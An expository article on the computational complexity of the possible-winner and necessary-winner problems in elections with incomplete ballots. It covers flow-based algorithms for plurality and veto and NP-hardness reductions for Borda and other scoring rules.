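# The possible-winner problem in elections and its computational complexity

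## What does the possible-winner problem ask?

The possible-winner problem is to decide whether a particular candidate can still win an election when the ballots are incomplete. It comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. It is equally a problem in theoretical computer science, because under most voting rules no known method of solving it stays practical as elections grow.

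Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (2020), a survey of the field, gives an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. Voter 1 has said only that a is her favourite. Voter 2 has said only that he prefers b to a. Voter 3 has given a full ranking, with c first, a second and b last. Under the plurality rule, the candidate with the most first places wins. Can c win, and is c certain to win? The example is small enough to settle by hand.

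Each voter has revealed a **partial vote**. This is a partial order over the candidates, meaning a set of comparisons of the form "x above y" in which no candidate is above itself, and x above y and y above z together imply x above z. If a partial vote doesn't determine the order of two candidates, they form an **undetermined pair**. Voter 1's ballot has one undetermined pair, b and c. Voter 2's has two, a with c and b with c. Voter 3's has none, so it is a full ranking, which also counts as a partial vote. So does a blank ballot, in which every pair is undetermined.

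A **completion** consists of one full ranking for each voter that agrees with every comparison in that voter's partial vote. With the best candidate written first, voter 1's ranking can be abc or acb, voter 2's can be bac, bca or cba, and voter 3's can only be cab. Voter 2's two undetermined pairs allow three rankings instead of four because someone who prefers b to a and a to c cannot also prefer c to b. There are therefore 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 completions.

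| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Plurality winners | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | cba | cab | c | c |
| abc | bca | cab | a, b, c | none |
| abc | bac | cab | a, b, c | a |
| acb | cba | cab | c | c |
| acb | bca | cab | a, b, c | c |
| acb | bac | cab | a, b, c | a |

The last column uses a different standard, the Condorcet winner, which is a candidate whom more than half of the voters prefer to each rival, taken one at a time. An election may have no Condorcet winner. In the second row, for example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

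A **possible winner** is a candidate who wins in at least one completion, and a **necessary winner** is one who wins in every completion. Under plurality, all three candidates are possible winners, and c is also a necessary winner because it holds or shares first place in all six rows. Under the Condorcet standard, only a and c are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the voting rule.

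When candidates can tie, a **co-winner** is any candidate in first place, and a **unique winner** is the only candidate there. Candidate c is alone at the top in two rows of the plurality column and shares the top in the other four. That makes c a necessary co-winner and a possible unique winner, but not a necessary unique winner, while a and b are possible co-winners who never win alone. If ties are broken in the order b, a, c, then b wins the four tied rows and c wins the other two, so there is no necessary winner.

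Now suppose voter 2 adds that he prefers a to c. Only the third and sixth rows remain. Candidate a becomes the necessary Condorcet winner, and b becomes the necessary winner under plurality with that tie-breaking order, even though voter 1 has still not ranked b against c.

Konczak and Lang introduced both notions in a 2005 workshop paper, *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*. They noted that adding a comparison to a ballot can only remove completions. The set of possible winners can therefore only shrink and the set of necessary winners can only grow, until the ballots are complete and the two sets coincide. A voting rule in their sense always elects somebody, so there is always at least one possible winner, but there may be no necessary winner.

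Xia and Conitzer observed in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* that c is a necessary unique winner exactly when no other candidate is a possible co-winner. We can therefore test whether c is a necessary unique winner by running any method for identifying possible co-winners once for each rival. However, c is not always a necessary co-winner when no rival is a possible unique winner. For example, under plurality with two complete ballots, dec and edc, d and e tie, so neither can win alone, but c still loses.

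### Where the question came from

Voting theory had mostly assumed that every voter ranks every candidate. Konczak and Lang considered three ways to handle incomplete rankings: apply the voting rule to every completion and collect the results, apply it to a few plausible completions (ideally just one), or rewrite the rule to work directly on partial orders. They chose the first because they considered it the most natural and the best fit for a voter who has a complete ranking that others know only in part. Their paper also gave a fast method for finding possible winners under scoring rules, but Xia and Conitzer later showed that the method rested on a subtle mistake.

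The possible-winner problem arises most often when elicitation, the process of finding out what voters want, is unfinished. Boutilier and Rosenschein (2016), in *Incomplete information and communication in voting*, point to the spread of voting methods from political elections to meeting schedules, product recommendations and group travel. In such settings there may be thousands of options, the stakes seldom justify asking everyone for a complete ranking, and partial rankings are often enough to find the right winner. An organiser may also infer rankings from voters' opinions on issues, as *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020) mentions, but these rankings rarely order every pair of options.

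The organiser of such a vote can use the possible and necessary winners to decide when to stop asking questions. Konczak and Lang showed that further questions are pointless exactly when the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same candidates. The three-voter election under plurality has not reached that point, because c is certain to be among the winners but a and b may or may not win too. Lang remarks that whether this matters depends on what the vote is for. The list of possible winners is also useful before the stopping point. In a poll to find a meeting date, people can free up the dates that can no longer win.

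When votes arrive late, some ballots are complete and the rest are blank, and the question is whether c can still come first. Voters who know everybody else's ballots and want to coordinate their own in favour of c face the same calculation. New candidates can also turn up after the voters have ranked the original ones, for instance when applicants for a job come forward after the first interviews. Every ballot then ranks the original candidates but not the new ones.

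Some voters leave a pair open because they cannot or will not compare the two. In *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2010) give the examples of a biography and a novel, which readers judge by very different criteria, and of two laptops, one faster and the other cheaper. They distinguish such cases from missing knowledge. In their model, an unranked pair is labelled either "incomparable", which is final, or "unknown", which a completion must resolve. Xia and Conitzer represent both kinds of gap the same way, in a partial order, and a completion ranks every pair. That is simpler, and it suits a voter who has not finished answering. But if a voter has no view on two candidates, a completion gives her a preference she does not hold, and "c can still win" then means only that c would win if she were forced to choose in c's favour.

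### The voting rules

Plurality is the simplest of the scoring rules, which give fixed points for each position on a ballot and elect the candidate with the highest total. With m candidates, the **scoring vector** is a list of m numbers that never increase from left to right. The four standard cases are these:

- Plurality has the vector (1, 0, ..., 0).
- Veto has (1, ..., 1, 0), so that a ballot gives a point to everyone except the candidate in last place.
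- k-approval has k ones followed by zeros. Plurality is the case k = 1 and veto the case k = m − 1.
- Borda has (m − 1, m − 2, ..., 0), so that a candidate earns one point for each rival below her on a ballot.

The result of the fifth completion in the table, acb, bca and cab, depends on the scoring vector. Plurality gives each candidate one point, so all three tie. Borda gives 2, 1 and 0 points for the three positions, so a gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, b gets 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 and c gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Candidate c also wins under veto, with three points to a's two and b's one. Across all six completions, however, c comes first under Borda in only four, once in a three-way tie, and loses to a in the two where voter 2 ranks c last. Candidate c is therefore still a possible winner under Borda, but no longer a necessary one.

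Many other rules use head-to-head contests, in which one candidate beats another if a majority of voters ranks the first above the second. Others eliminate candidates in rounds. The definitions in the table follow Xia and Conitzer.

| Rule | Who wins |
|---|---|
| Copeland | The candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests (a tied contest usually counts half) |
| Maximin | The candidate with the most supporters in her worst head-to-head contest |
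| Bucklin | The candidate who needs the smallest k for more than half of the voters to rank her in their top k |
| Ranked pairs | The top of a ranking that one builds pair by pair, strongest majority first, skipping any pair that contradicts earlier ones |
| Voting trees | The last candidate left in a knockout tournament of head-to-head contests with a fixed bracket |
| Plurality with runoff | The majority's choice between the two candidates with the most first places |
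| STV (single transferable vote) | The last candidate left when, round by round, the one with the fewest first places drops out and her votes pass to the next candidate on each ballot |

Ties can arise during the last four procedures. When they do, Xia and Conitzer count c as a winner if at least one way of breaking the ties makes c win.

### What makes a problem hard

Listing all completions worked for three voters, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of candidates or voters grows. A blank ballot over 10 candidates has 10 × 9 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800 completions, and two such ballots can be completed in about 13 trillion ways. Even if 50 voters each leave only one pair of candidates undetermined, the election has 2⁵⁰ completions, more than a thousand trillion.

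A question with a huge number of cases can still be easy if there is a shortcut that avoids checking them one by one. For example, a shelf of books can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but putting the books in alphabetical order takes an afternoon. The possible-winner problem has such a shortcut for some voting rules. Arguing that it has none for others requires the vocabulary of computational complexity.

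Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. For an input of length n = 60, n³ is 216,000, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defends the custom of equating polynomial time with practical feasibility, arguing that the two match well for problems that come up naturally. He concedes that they do not always match, since a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless even for n = 10.

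The class **NP** contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity: finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a significantly faster way than trying all groups of 300, but checking the friendships in a proposed group is easy.

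The possible-winner problem has the same structure, with a completion in which c wins as its certificate. To check the certificate, one compares each full ranking with the partial vote it extends and then counts the votes. This takes polynomial time if the rule allows votes to be counted in polynomial time, and Konczak and Lang concluded that the problem is in NP for all such rules. The condition matters because for a few rules, including Dodgson's and Young's, finding the winner is hard even when every ballot is complete.

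For the necessary-winner problem, the certificate proves a no-answer instead of a yes-answer. Because c must win in every completion, a single completion in which c loses proves that c is not a necessary winner. Problems whose no-answers have certificates that can be checked quickly form the class **coNP**, and the necessary-winner problem belongs to this class under the same condition.

A problem in NP can still be easy, since every problem in P is also in NP. To show that a problem is hard, researchers use a **reduction**. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each input for A into an input for B with the same answer. If B had a fast algorithm, A would have one too, because we could translate A's input and then solve B. So if A has no fast algorithm, neither does B. To show that finding possible winners is hard, researchers must therefore translate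 a problem already known to be hard into an election, not the reverse.

A problem is **NP-complete** if it lies in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A year later Richard Karp added 20 more problems, and the list has since grown far longer. Because reductions can be chained together, showing that a new problem in NP is NP-complete takes a reduction from only one problem already on the list. For most voting rules, Xia and Conitzer start from exact cover by 3-sets. The input is a set of elements and a collection of triples, and the question is whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once. With the elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first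 and last triples do. A reduction turns the triples into partial votes so that c has a winning completion exactly when a cover exists. The hardest problems in coNP are similarly called **coNP-complete**.

A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Whether they are the same is still unknown. Fortnow, writing on 3 December 2026, calls this the biggest open question in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He is convinced that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. The NP-completeness of the possible-winner problem under Borda therefore means that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

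It also concerns only the worst case. On that condition, it rules out an algorithm that is fast on every election, but an algorithm could still be fast on nearly all the elections people actually hold. Pini and colleagues make this point about their own hardness results, which they describe as only a start, and cite evidence that the closely related task of manipulating an election may often be easy in practice.

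The problem's difficulty also depends on which elections are allowed. The standard setting, which Xia and Conitzer adopt, gives every vote the same weight and doesn't limit the number of candidates. If votes count equally but the number of candidates is fixed, all that matters is how many voters have each ranking. Three candidates allow six rankings, so n voters can produce at most (n + 1)⁶ different tallies, and a computer can check them all in polynomial time. The exponent is the number of possible rankings, which is already 3,628,800 for 10 candidates, so this guarantee is of little practical use even when there are fairly few candidates. If votes have different weights, it also matters who cast which ballot, and the possible-winner problem is NP-complete under several common rules, including Borda and veto, even with a bounded number of candidates.

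## Which versions can be answered quickly?

Some versions of the problem have fast algorithms even when the number of candidates is unlimited. Plurality is the simplest case, because only the first place on each ballot matters. To find out whether c can win, we only have to choose a top candidate for each voter, not a full ranking.

### Possible winners under plurality

A candidate can come first in some completion of a partial vote exactly when the partial vote ranks nobody above her. Putting c first wherever possible is safe, because c gains a point and no rival does. This gives c the highest possible score, which we call s(c). A rival must come first on each remaining ballot. Candidate c can win if the rivals can divide those first places without any of them getting too many for c to win with s(c) points.

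Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, treat this sharing-out as a network flow problem. A flow network works like a system of one-way pipes. It has a source, a target and some junctions (nodes) in between, and each pipe (arc) has a capacity, the most it can carry. The task is to send as much as possible from the source to the target, and standard algorithms do this in polynomial time. The whole procedure is as follows:

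1. Put c first on every ballot that ranks nobody above c. The number of these ballots is s(c).
2. Make one node for each remaining ballot and one for each rival.
3. Draw an arc of capacity 1 from the source to each remaining ballot, because each has one first place to give away.
4. Draw an arc of capacity 1 from a ballot to a rival if that rival can come first on that ballot.
5. Draw an arc from each rival to the target. Its capacity is the largest number of first places the rival may have, which is s(c) if c may share the win and s(c) − 1 if c must win alone.
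6. Find the largest flow. Candidate c is a possible winner exactly when the flow is as large as the number of remaining ballots.

Because all the capacities are whole numbers, some maximum flow uses only whole units, and in that flow no ballot splits its first place between two rivals.

Take an election with three candidates and five voters:

| Vote | What the voter has said | Who can come first |
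|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | a, b or c |
| 2 | c above a | b or c |
| 3 | a above b and c | a |
| 4 and 5 | a and b above c | a or b |

Candidate c can come first on votes 1 and 2, so s(c) = 2, and three first places remain for a and b. If c may share the win, a and b can each take up to two. Suppose the algorithm first sends votes 4 and 5 to a. This fills a, the only candidate vote 3 can go to, so the algorithm moves vote 4 to b to make room for vote 3. All three votes have now reached the target, with two first places for a and one for b, so c ties with a. Each such rerouting adds one unit to the flow, so the algorithm needs at most one search of the network per ballot, plus a last one to confirm that no more votes will fit.

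If c must win alone, a and b can each take only one first place. Together they can take only two of the three votes, so c cannot be a unique winner. Whenever the answer is no, a classical theorem about flows guarantees that it can be explained in the same way, by some group of ballots that outnumbers the first places its possible first choices can take in total.

*Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* describes two ways to shorten the computation in practice. A candidate who is already first on more than half of the ballots is certain to win, so there is no need to build a network for her. With m candidates, somebody always gets at least 1/m of the first places, so a candidate who cannot reach that share is certain to lose.

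The network-flow method works because each ballot has a single place to fill. Under 2-approval, a ballot gives out two points, and if it ranks x above y, y can get a point only if x gets the other one. A flow network cannot represent that condition, and the possible-winner problem for 2-approval is NP-complete.

### Possible winners under veto

Veto also counts only one place in each vote, the last, and the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Betzler and Dorn's algorithm for veto therefore mirrors the one for plurality, except that each rival must get a minimum number of last places, rather than at most a certain number of first places.

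Candidate c is forced into last place only on ballots that rank all the other candidates above it. Suppose there are L of these, and c is placed above last on all other ballots. For c to share the win, every rival must then take at least L last places, and for c to win alone, at least L + 1. In the network, an arc now runs from the source to each rival, with capacity equal to this minimum. An arc of capacity 1 runs from each rival to each remaining ballot on which that rival can come last, and another runs from each of these ballots to the target. Candidate c is a possible winner exactly when some flow fills all the arcs out of the source, so that every rival gets the required number of last places. Any ballot left over can put any rival last whom its ranking allows there, since another last place only hurts that rival.

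In the five-vote election, c is worse off under veto than under plurality. Votes 4 and 5 both put c last, so c can win or tie only if a and b are each put last at least twice. That takes four votes, and only three remain. If a sixth voter hands in a blank ballot, votes 1 and 2 can put a last, votes 3 and 6 can put b last, and all three candidates tie.

### Necessary winners under any scoring rule

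Xia and Conitzer gave an algorithm for finding necessary winners that works for every scoring rule, including rules such as Borda for which finding possible winners is NP-complete. It searches for a completion in which c loses. One rival with a higher score is enough to make c lose, so the algorithm can check each rival separately, ignoring the others' scores.

Let w be the rival. On each ballot, w's lead over c is w's points minus c's points, and w's total lead is the sum of these leads. Each ballot can be completed independently of the others, so maximizing w's lead on each ballot separately also maximizes the total.

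If the ballot does not rank c above w, one completion can give w its best possible position and c its worst. Let U be the set containing w and everyone ranked above w, and let D be the set containing c and everyone ranked below c. No candidate can be in both sets, because that would put c above w. The completion can therefore place U at the top, with w last in U, and D at the bottom, with c first in D. With m candidates, w is then in position |U| and c in position m + 1 − |D|, where |U| and |D| are the sizes of the sets.

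If the ballot does rank c above w, the sets overlap. The overlap, which Xia and Conitzer call the block, consists of c, w and everyone the ballot ranks between them. The aim is now to keep c's lead over w as small as possible. The algorithm places all candidates outside the block above c or below w, so that c and w are as close together as possible. It then tries every position in the ranking that the ballot allows for the block.

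The best position for the block depends on the scoring vector. Suppose a ballot with five candidates ranks c above d and d above w, and leaves the other two candidates unranked. The block then has three members and can stand in three places. The table shows how many points c leads w by in each place. Its last row uses the top five scores from the Formula 1 racing points system introduced in 2010.

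| Scoring vector | Block in positions 1–3 | Positions 2–4 | Positions 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2-approval (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Veto (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Formula 1 (25, 18, 15, 12, 10) | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Under Borda, the block's position makes no difference. Under 2-approval and the Formula 1 scores, w does best with the block at the bottom, where c's lead is smallest. Under veto, w must stay out of last place.

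For each rival w, the algorithm adds up w's largest possible leads over c across all the ballots. If any rival's total is positive, c is not a necessary co-winner. If any rival's total is zero or more, c is not a necessary unique winner. With 20 candidates and 1,000 voters, the algorithm tries fewer than 400,000 positions.

The algorithm gives the same answers as the list of completions for Lang's three-voter election, in which voter 1 puts a first, voter 2 prefers b to a, and voter 3 ranks c first, a second and b third. Under Borda, a can lead c by at most two points on the first ballot and one on the second, and trails by one on the third. These add up to two, so c is not a necessary winner. Under plurality, the largest possible leads over c are 1, 0 and −1 for a, and 0, 1 and −1 for b. Both sets add up to zero, so each rival can at best tie with c, and c is certain to finish at least tied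 for first.

The method that Konczak and Lang published in 2005 lacked the block. It compared c's lowest possible total with each rival's highest possible total, without checking whether both could occur in the same completion. For example, suppose a Borda election has candidates c, w, x and y and three ballots: wcxy, cwxy, and one that specifies only that c is above w. The two complete ballots give c and w five points each. On the third, c can drop to third place, worth one point, and w can rise to second, worth two. Since c's lowest total is 6 and w's highest is 7, the 2005 test would wrongly reject c as a necessary winner. But c is above w on the third ballot in every completion, so c always finishes ahead of w. Candidates x and y can reach at most five and three points, so c is certain to win. Xia and Conitzer's algorithm finds this because it takes both scores from the same completion.

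Listing all the necessary winners would require running the algorithm once per candidate. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* reduces the work by first computing each candidate's highest possible score. A candidate c can be a necessary winner only if no other candidate w has a higher maximum, because c would lose in any completion where w reached that score. The method then compares each remaining candidate with its strongest rivals first, so that it tends to find a defeat early if there is one.

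### Why possible winners are different

Reversing the algorithm, so that it completes each ballot to maximise c's lead over w, gives a quick way to rule candidates out. If c cannot catch w even then, c is not a possible winner. But the test cannot confirm that c is a possible winner, because c may be able to catch each rival separately but not all of them at once.

The five-vote plurality election shows why. Candidate c finishes ahead of a only if votes 4 and 5 both go to b, which leaves a with one first place. It finishes ahead of b only if at least one of those votes goes to a. Each condition can be met in some completion, but no completion meets both, so c cannot win alone.

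If we add two more ballots that rank a and b above c, a and b must share five first places, so one of them gets at least three and beats c, which still has two. But a could have only one first place, and b could have none. Konczak and Lang's test for possible winners compares c's best score with each rival's worst score, so it would wrongly classify c as a possible winner.

To prove that c is not a necessary winner, we can choose one rival and build a completion in that rival's favor. But proving that c is a possible winner requires a single completion that holds off every rival, and points withheld from one rival may have to go to another. The flow algorithms for plurality and veto handle all the rivals at once. For nearly every other scoring rule, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP.

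### Condorcet winners

The conflict between rivals disappears when c has to be a Condorcet winner, because only c's own head-to-head contests then matter. Raising c as high as possible on every ballot maximizes its support against every rival at once, so we only need to check one completion.

Konczak and Lang reduced the tests for possible and necessary Condorcet winners to a count. Against each rival, candidate c gains one point for every ballot that ranks c above the rival and loses one for every ballot that ranks the rival above c. A ballot that leaves the pair undetermined adds a point in the test for a possible winner and subtracts one in the test for a necessary winner. Candidate c passes if the total is positive against every rival. The count doesn't require constructing a completion, and the work grows in proportion to the number of ballots times the number of rivals.

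In Lang's election, c scores −1 against a on the first ballot and +1 on the third, and the second is undetermined. Against b, c scores +1 on the third ballot, and the first two are undetermined. The highest totals c can reach are therefore 1 against a and 3 against b, so c is a possible Condorcet winner. Its lowest possible total against a is −1, so it is not a necessary Condorcet winner. Every ballot ranks a against b, and b's total against a is −1, so b cannot become the Condorcet winner however voters complete their ballots.

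The count also works when votes have different weights, because each ballot can contribute its weight instead of one point. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) contrasts this with sequential majority voting, in which candidates meet one after another in head-to-head votes. Even with three candidates, weights make it NP-complete to decide whether a candidate can win such a sequence under some completion and some order of the contests.

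*Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) describes a test that an organiser can run while still collecting votes, to check whether the answers so far settle if there is a Condorcet winner. If some candidate already has more than half of the total weight behind her against each rival, she is the Condorcet winner whatever the remaining answers are. If every candidate already has some rival whom voters with at least half of the weight prefer to her, there cannot be a Condorcet winner. Otherwise the matter is still open. The test takes polynomial time for any number of candidates, whether the organiser collects whole ballots or asks about one pair of candidates at a time.

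Rules such as Copeland and maximin elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Otherwise, the result also depends on how the rivals fare against each other. Konczak and Lang noted that separate upper and lower bounds are not enough for these rules, and under Copeland even the necessary-winner problem is coNP-complete.

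## Why is it hard for almost every scoring rule?

The possible-winner problem is in P for plurality and veto but NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule, whether candidate c has to win alone or may share first place.

A scoring rule is pure if we get its vector for one more candidate by inserting a single value into the old vector. Borda is pure, since (2, 1, 0) becomes (3, 2, 1, 0), and so are the other scoring rules in common use. The condition excludes rules that switch to a different kind of vector as candidates are added, such as one that works like plurality for even numbers of candidates and like Borda for odd numbers. Betzler and Dorn note that their hardness proofs still cover a mixture of this kind. But if the hard vectors exist only for a few widely spaced numbers of candidates, there may be no election of a suitable size for a reduction to translate its input into.

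Adding a constant to every value in a vector, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, never changes who wins. The vector (5, 3, ..., 3, 1) is therefore equivalent to (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), and we can always assume that last place is worth zero points.

### How the theorem came about

In 2005, a flawed test by Konczak and Lang made possible winners look easy to find under every scoring rule. Xia and Conitzer corrected this in 2008 by proving that the problem is NP-complete for rules whose scores fall by the same amount three times in a row from one place to the next, then fall again by any amount. Borda meets this condition because each place is worth one point less than the place above.

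The condition doesn't cover k-approval, whose vector drops only once, or a vector whose values halve from place to place, since no two of its drops are equal. Betzler and Dorn settled nearly all of the remaining cases in 2009, leaving open only the rule with the vector (2, 1, ..., 1, 0). Baumeister and Rothe (2011), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, proved that this rule is hard too, a result they had announced in a short paper in 2010.

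A dichotomy is a theorem that divides all the problems in some class into easy and hard ones, with a simple test to tell which are which. Baumeister and Rothe credit the first one in computer science to Thomas Schaefer, who in 1978 separated the easy variants of satisfiability from the hard ones.

### One candidate and a chain

Each hardness proof constructs an election in which partial votes encode a problem already known to be hard, and complete votes determine how many more points each rival can collect before overtaking c.

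Betzler and Dorn give a simplified version of Xia and Conitzer's reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing triples that cover every element exactly once. For example, if the elements are E = {1, ..., 6} and the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4}, the only exact cover consists of the first two triples.

The election has ten candidates: one for each element, named 1 to 6, plus c, two special candidates x and w, and a dummy d who never comes close to winning. Borda therefore gives 9 points for first place and 0 for last.

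Each triple becomes one partial vote. The vote for {1, 2, 3} ranks x, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, which we can call the chain. Below the chain come c and all the others in a fixed order. The only candidate without a fixed place is w. The vote places w above c but leaves open where w stands in relation to the chain, so w can take any of the first five places. These are the two extremes:

| Points | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 to 0 |
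|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w first | w | x | 1 | 2 | 3 | c, 4, 5, 6, d |
| w fifth | x | 1 | 2 | 3 | w | c, 4, 5, 6, d |

If w moves from first to fifth place, w loses four points and everyone in the chain gains one. Candidate c gets four points either way.

Let |V| be the number of partial votes and |E| the number of elements. The complete votes are chosen so that c wins or ties only if the rivals stay within these limits:

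- Candidate x comes first in at most |E|/3 votes. Candidate w must therefore come before x in at least |V| − |E|/3 votes.
- Candidate w gets no more points than it would from |V| − |E|/3 first places and |E|/3 fifth places.
- Each element candidate moves up at most once.

In the example, |V| is 3 and |E|/3 is 2. Because of x, at least one vote must put w first. That vote gives w 9 points out of a limit of 9 + 5 + 5 = 19. The other two votes give w at least 5 points each, so they must both put w fifth, and no place in between will do. The only freedom left is which vote puts w first:

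| w first in the vote for | w fifth in the votes for | Extra points for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | c ties for first place |
| {4, 5, 6} | {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 and 3 beat c |
| {1, 2, 3} | {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4} | 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 4 beats c |

The chosen triples are those whose votes put w fifth. If two chosen triples overlap, the element they share moves up twice and overtakes c. If none overlap, the |E|/3 chosen triples contain all |E| elements, so they form an exact cover. Conversely, given any exact cover, we can complete the votes so that c wins. The possible-winner problem under Borda is therefore NP-complete.

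### How complete votes set the limits

The argument depends on giving each rival its own limit. A single extra ballot changes everyone's score at once, so Betzler and Dorn use **circular blocks**, in which each ranking is the previous one with its top candidate moved to the bottom. With candidates c, a, b and d, the block consists of cabd, abdc, bdca and dcab. Every candidate occupies every position once, so under Borda each gets 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 points.

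To put b one point behind c without affecting a, we swap b with the dummy d in the first ranking, which becomes cadb. Now b has 5 points and d has 7, while c and a still have 6. This puts d in the lead, so we add the rankings cabd, abcd and bcad, in which d is always last and the other three each take first, second and third place once. They gain 6 points each and d gains none. The totals are then 12 for c and a, 11 for b and 7 for d.

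Repeating such swaps produces any margins the reduction needs. In the ten-candidate election, suppose the candidates below c in each partial vote are in numerical order, with d last. Then c must finish the complete votes 14 points ahead of x and 7 ahead of w, while candidate 6 may be up to 4 points ahead of c. With exactly these margins, the exact cover makes w, x and all six element candidates tie with c for first place. If c has to win alone, the complete votes can give it a slightly larger lead.

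A reduction must run in polynomial time, so it can use only polynomially many complete votes. Even the enormous margins that arise with a vector such as (2ᵐ, 2ᵐ⁻¹, ..., 0) don't necessarily require many votes, because a single swap can shift a candidate's total by a whole score value, however large. In all but one of Betzler and Dorn's constructions, each limit is a sum of no more score values than there are partial votes, so a modest number of blocks is enough. The exception needs only a small adjustment.

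### When the drops are unequal

Under Borda, an element candidate gains one point whenever w moves behind it, wherever it stands in the chain. When the drops between places are unequal, the gain can depend on the candidate's place in the chain. Suppose the values halve from place to place, starting with 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32. When w goes from first to fifth place, the first element in the chain rises from third to second and gains 128 points, the next gains 64 and the last gains 32. Candidate 2 would gain 64 points in the vote for {1, 2, 3} but 128 in the vote for {2, 3, 4}. A limit high enough to allow the 128-point gain might also allow two 64-point gains.

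Betzler and Dorn solve this by writing three votes for each triple and rotating its elements. The chains for {1, 2, 3} begin x, 1, 2, 3; x, 2, 3, 1; and x, 3, 1, 2. If w goes to the bottom of all three chains, each element gains 128 + 64 + 32 = 224 points in total, and the same is true of every other triple.

This works only if w goes to the bottom in all three votes for a triple or in none of them. To ensure this, the construction extends the chains with extra candidates, which we can call guards, that also move up when w goes to the bottom. Each guard can move up at most |E|/3 times, which is the number of triples in an exact cover.

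The triples are numbered from 1 to t, and each number j has two guards, gⱼ and hⱼ. Guard gⱼ is in the first vote for triple j and every later triple, and in the second vote for every earlier triple. For each triple, hⱼ is in the other of these two votes. So g₁ is in all the first votes and h₁ is in all the second votes, which means w can go to the bottom in at most |E|/3 first votes and at most |E|/3 second votes. A similar guard imposes the same limit on the third votes. Since w has to go to the bottom |E| times in total, it must do so in exactly |E|/3 votes of each kind.

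Among the triples before j, gⱼ would move up too many times if w went to the bottom more often in the second votes than in the first, and hⱼ would move up too many times if the reverse were true. The two counts must therefore be equal for every j, which is possible only if, in each triple, w goes to the bottom in both votes or in neither. Another family of guards links the first votes to the third votes in the same way.

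All these guards need positions with different values, because a candidate gains no points by moving up between positions of equal value. Dummy candidates can fill the surplus positions if the scoring vector repeats some values but still has enough different ones. The method fails when the vector has only a few different values, and the proof then needs a different approach.

### Vectors with a long flat stretch

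A counting argument splits the proof into two cases. A vector with n(n + 1) places either contains more than n different values or repeats one value at least n + 1 times, because n values that each appear at most n times fill only n² places. Values never increase from left to right, so equal values are adjacent. A long enough vector therefore has either enough different values for the guards or a long run of equal values.

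Moving one place within a run of positions with equal scores doesn't change a candidate's score, so the reduction has to work at the edges of the run. Betzler and Dorn start with (m − 2)-approval, where each voter gives one point to every candidate except the bottom two. Suppose a partial vote ranks a above b. If a ends up in one of the bottom two places, b must be in the other. The ballot thus encodes the implication that if a gets no point, b gets none either.

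They use such implications to encode Multicolored Clique. The input is a network in which each node has one of k colours and links only join nodes of different colours. The task is to decide whether we can pick one node of each colour so that all k are linked to one another.

The complete votes let most rivals gain at most one point fewer than the number of partial votes, so each of these rivals must miss out on a point in at least one partial vote. If there are t links between the red and the green nodes, t − 1 identical partial votes can each put the pair of candidates for any one of these links in the bottom two places. These votes can cover all the links but one, and the remaining link is the one selected. Other partial votes select a node of each colour in a similar way.

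The candidates for the selected nodes and links must still miss a point, and they can all do so on the remaining ballots only if the selected links join the selected nodes. On one of these ballots, for instance, the candidate for a red–green link can take one of the two bottom places only if a candidate for the link's red end takes the other. If that end is not the selected red node, its candidate has already missed a point elsewhere and takes a bottom place that another candidate needs.

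This matters because the construction has no spare bottom places. With three colours, two nodes of each colour and two links between each pair of colours, there are 24 partial votes and so 48 bottom places. For c to win, the rivals must take all 48 between them, so if one takes more than its share, another takes too few and beats c.

For rules such as 2-approval, where the flat stretch is at the bottom of the vector, Betzler and Dorn turn the construction upside down. When a ballot ranks a above b, b can get a point only if a does. Other vectors with two or more places above the flat stretch have top values that grow too steeply for this to work, and they need separate reductions from exact cover. The cases are as follows:

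| Places outside the flat stretch | Example | Source of the hardness proof |
|---|---|---|
| One above, none below | Plurality | None: the problem is in P |
| None above, one below | Veto | None: the problem is in P |
| Two or more below | (m − 2)-approval | Multicolored Clique |
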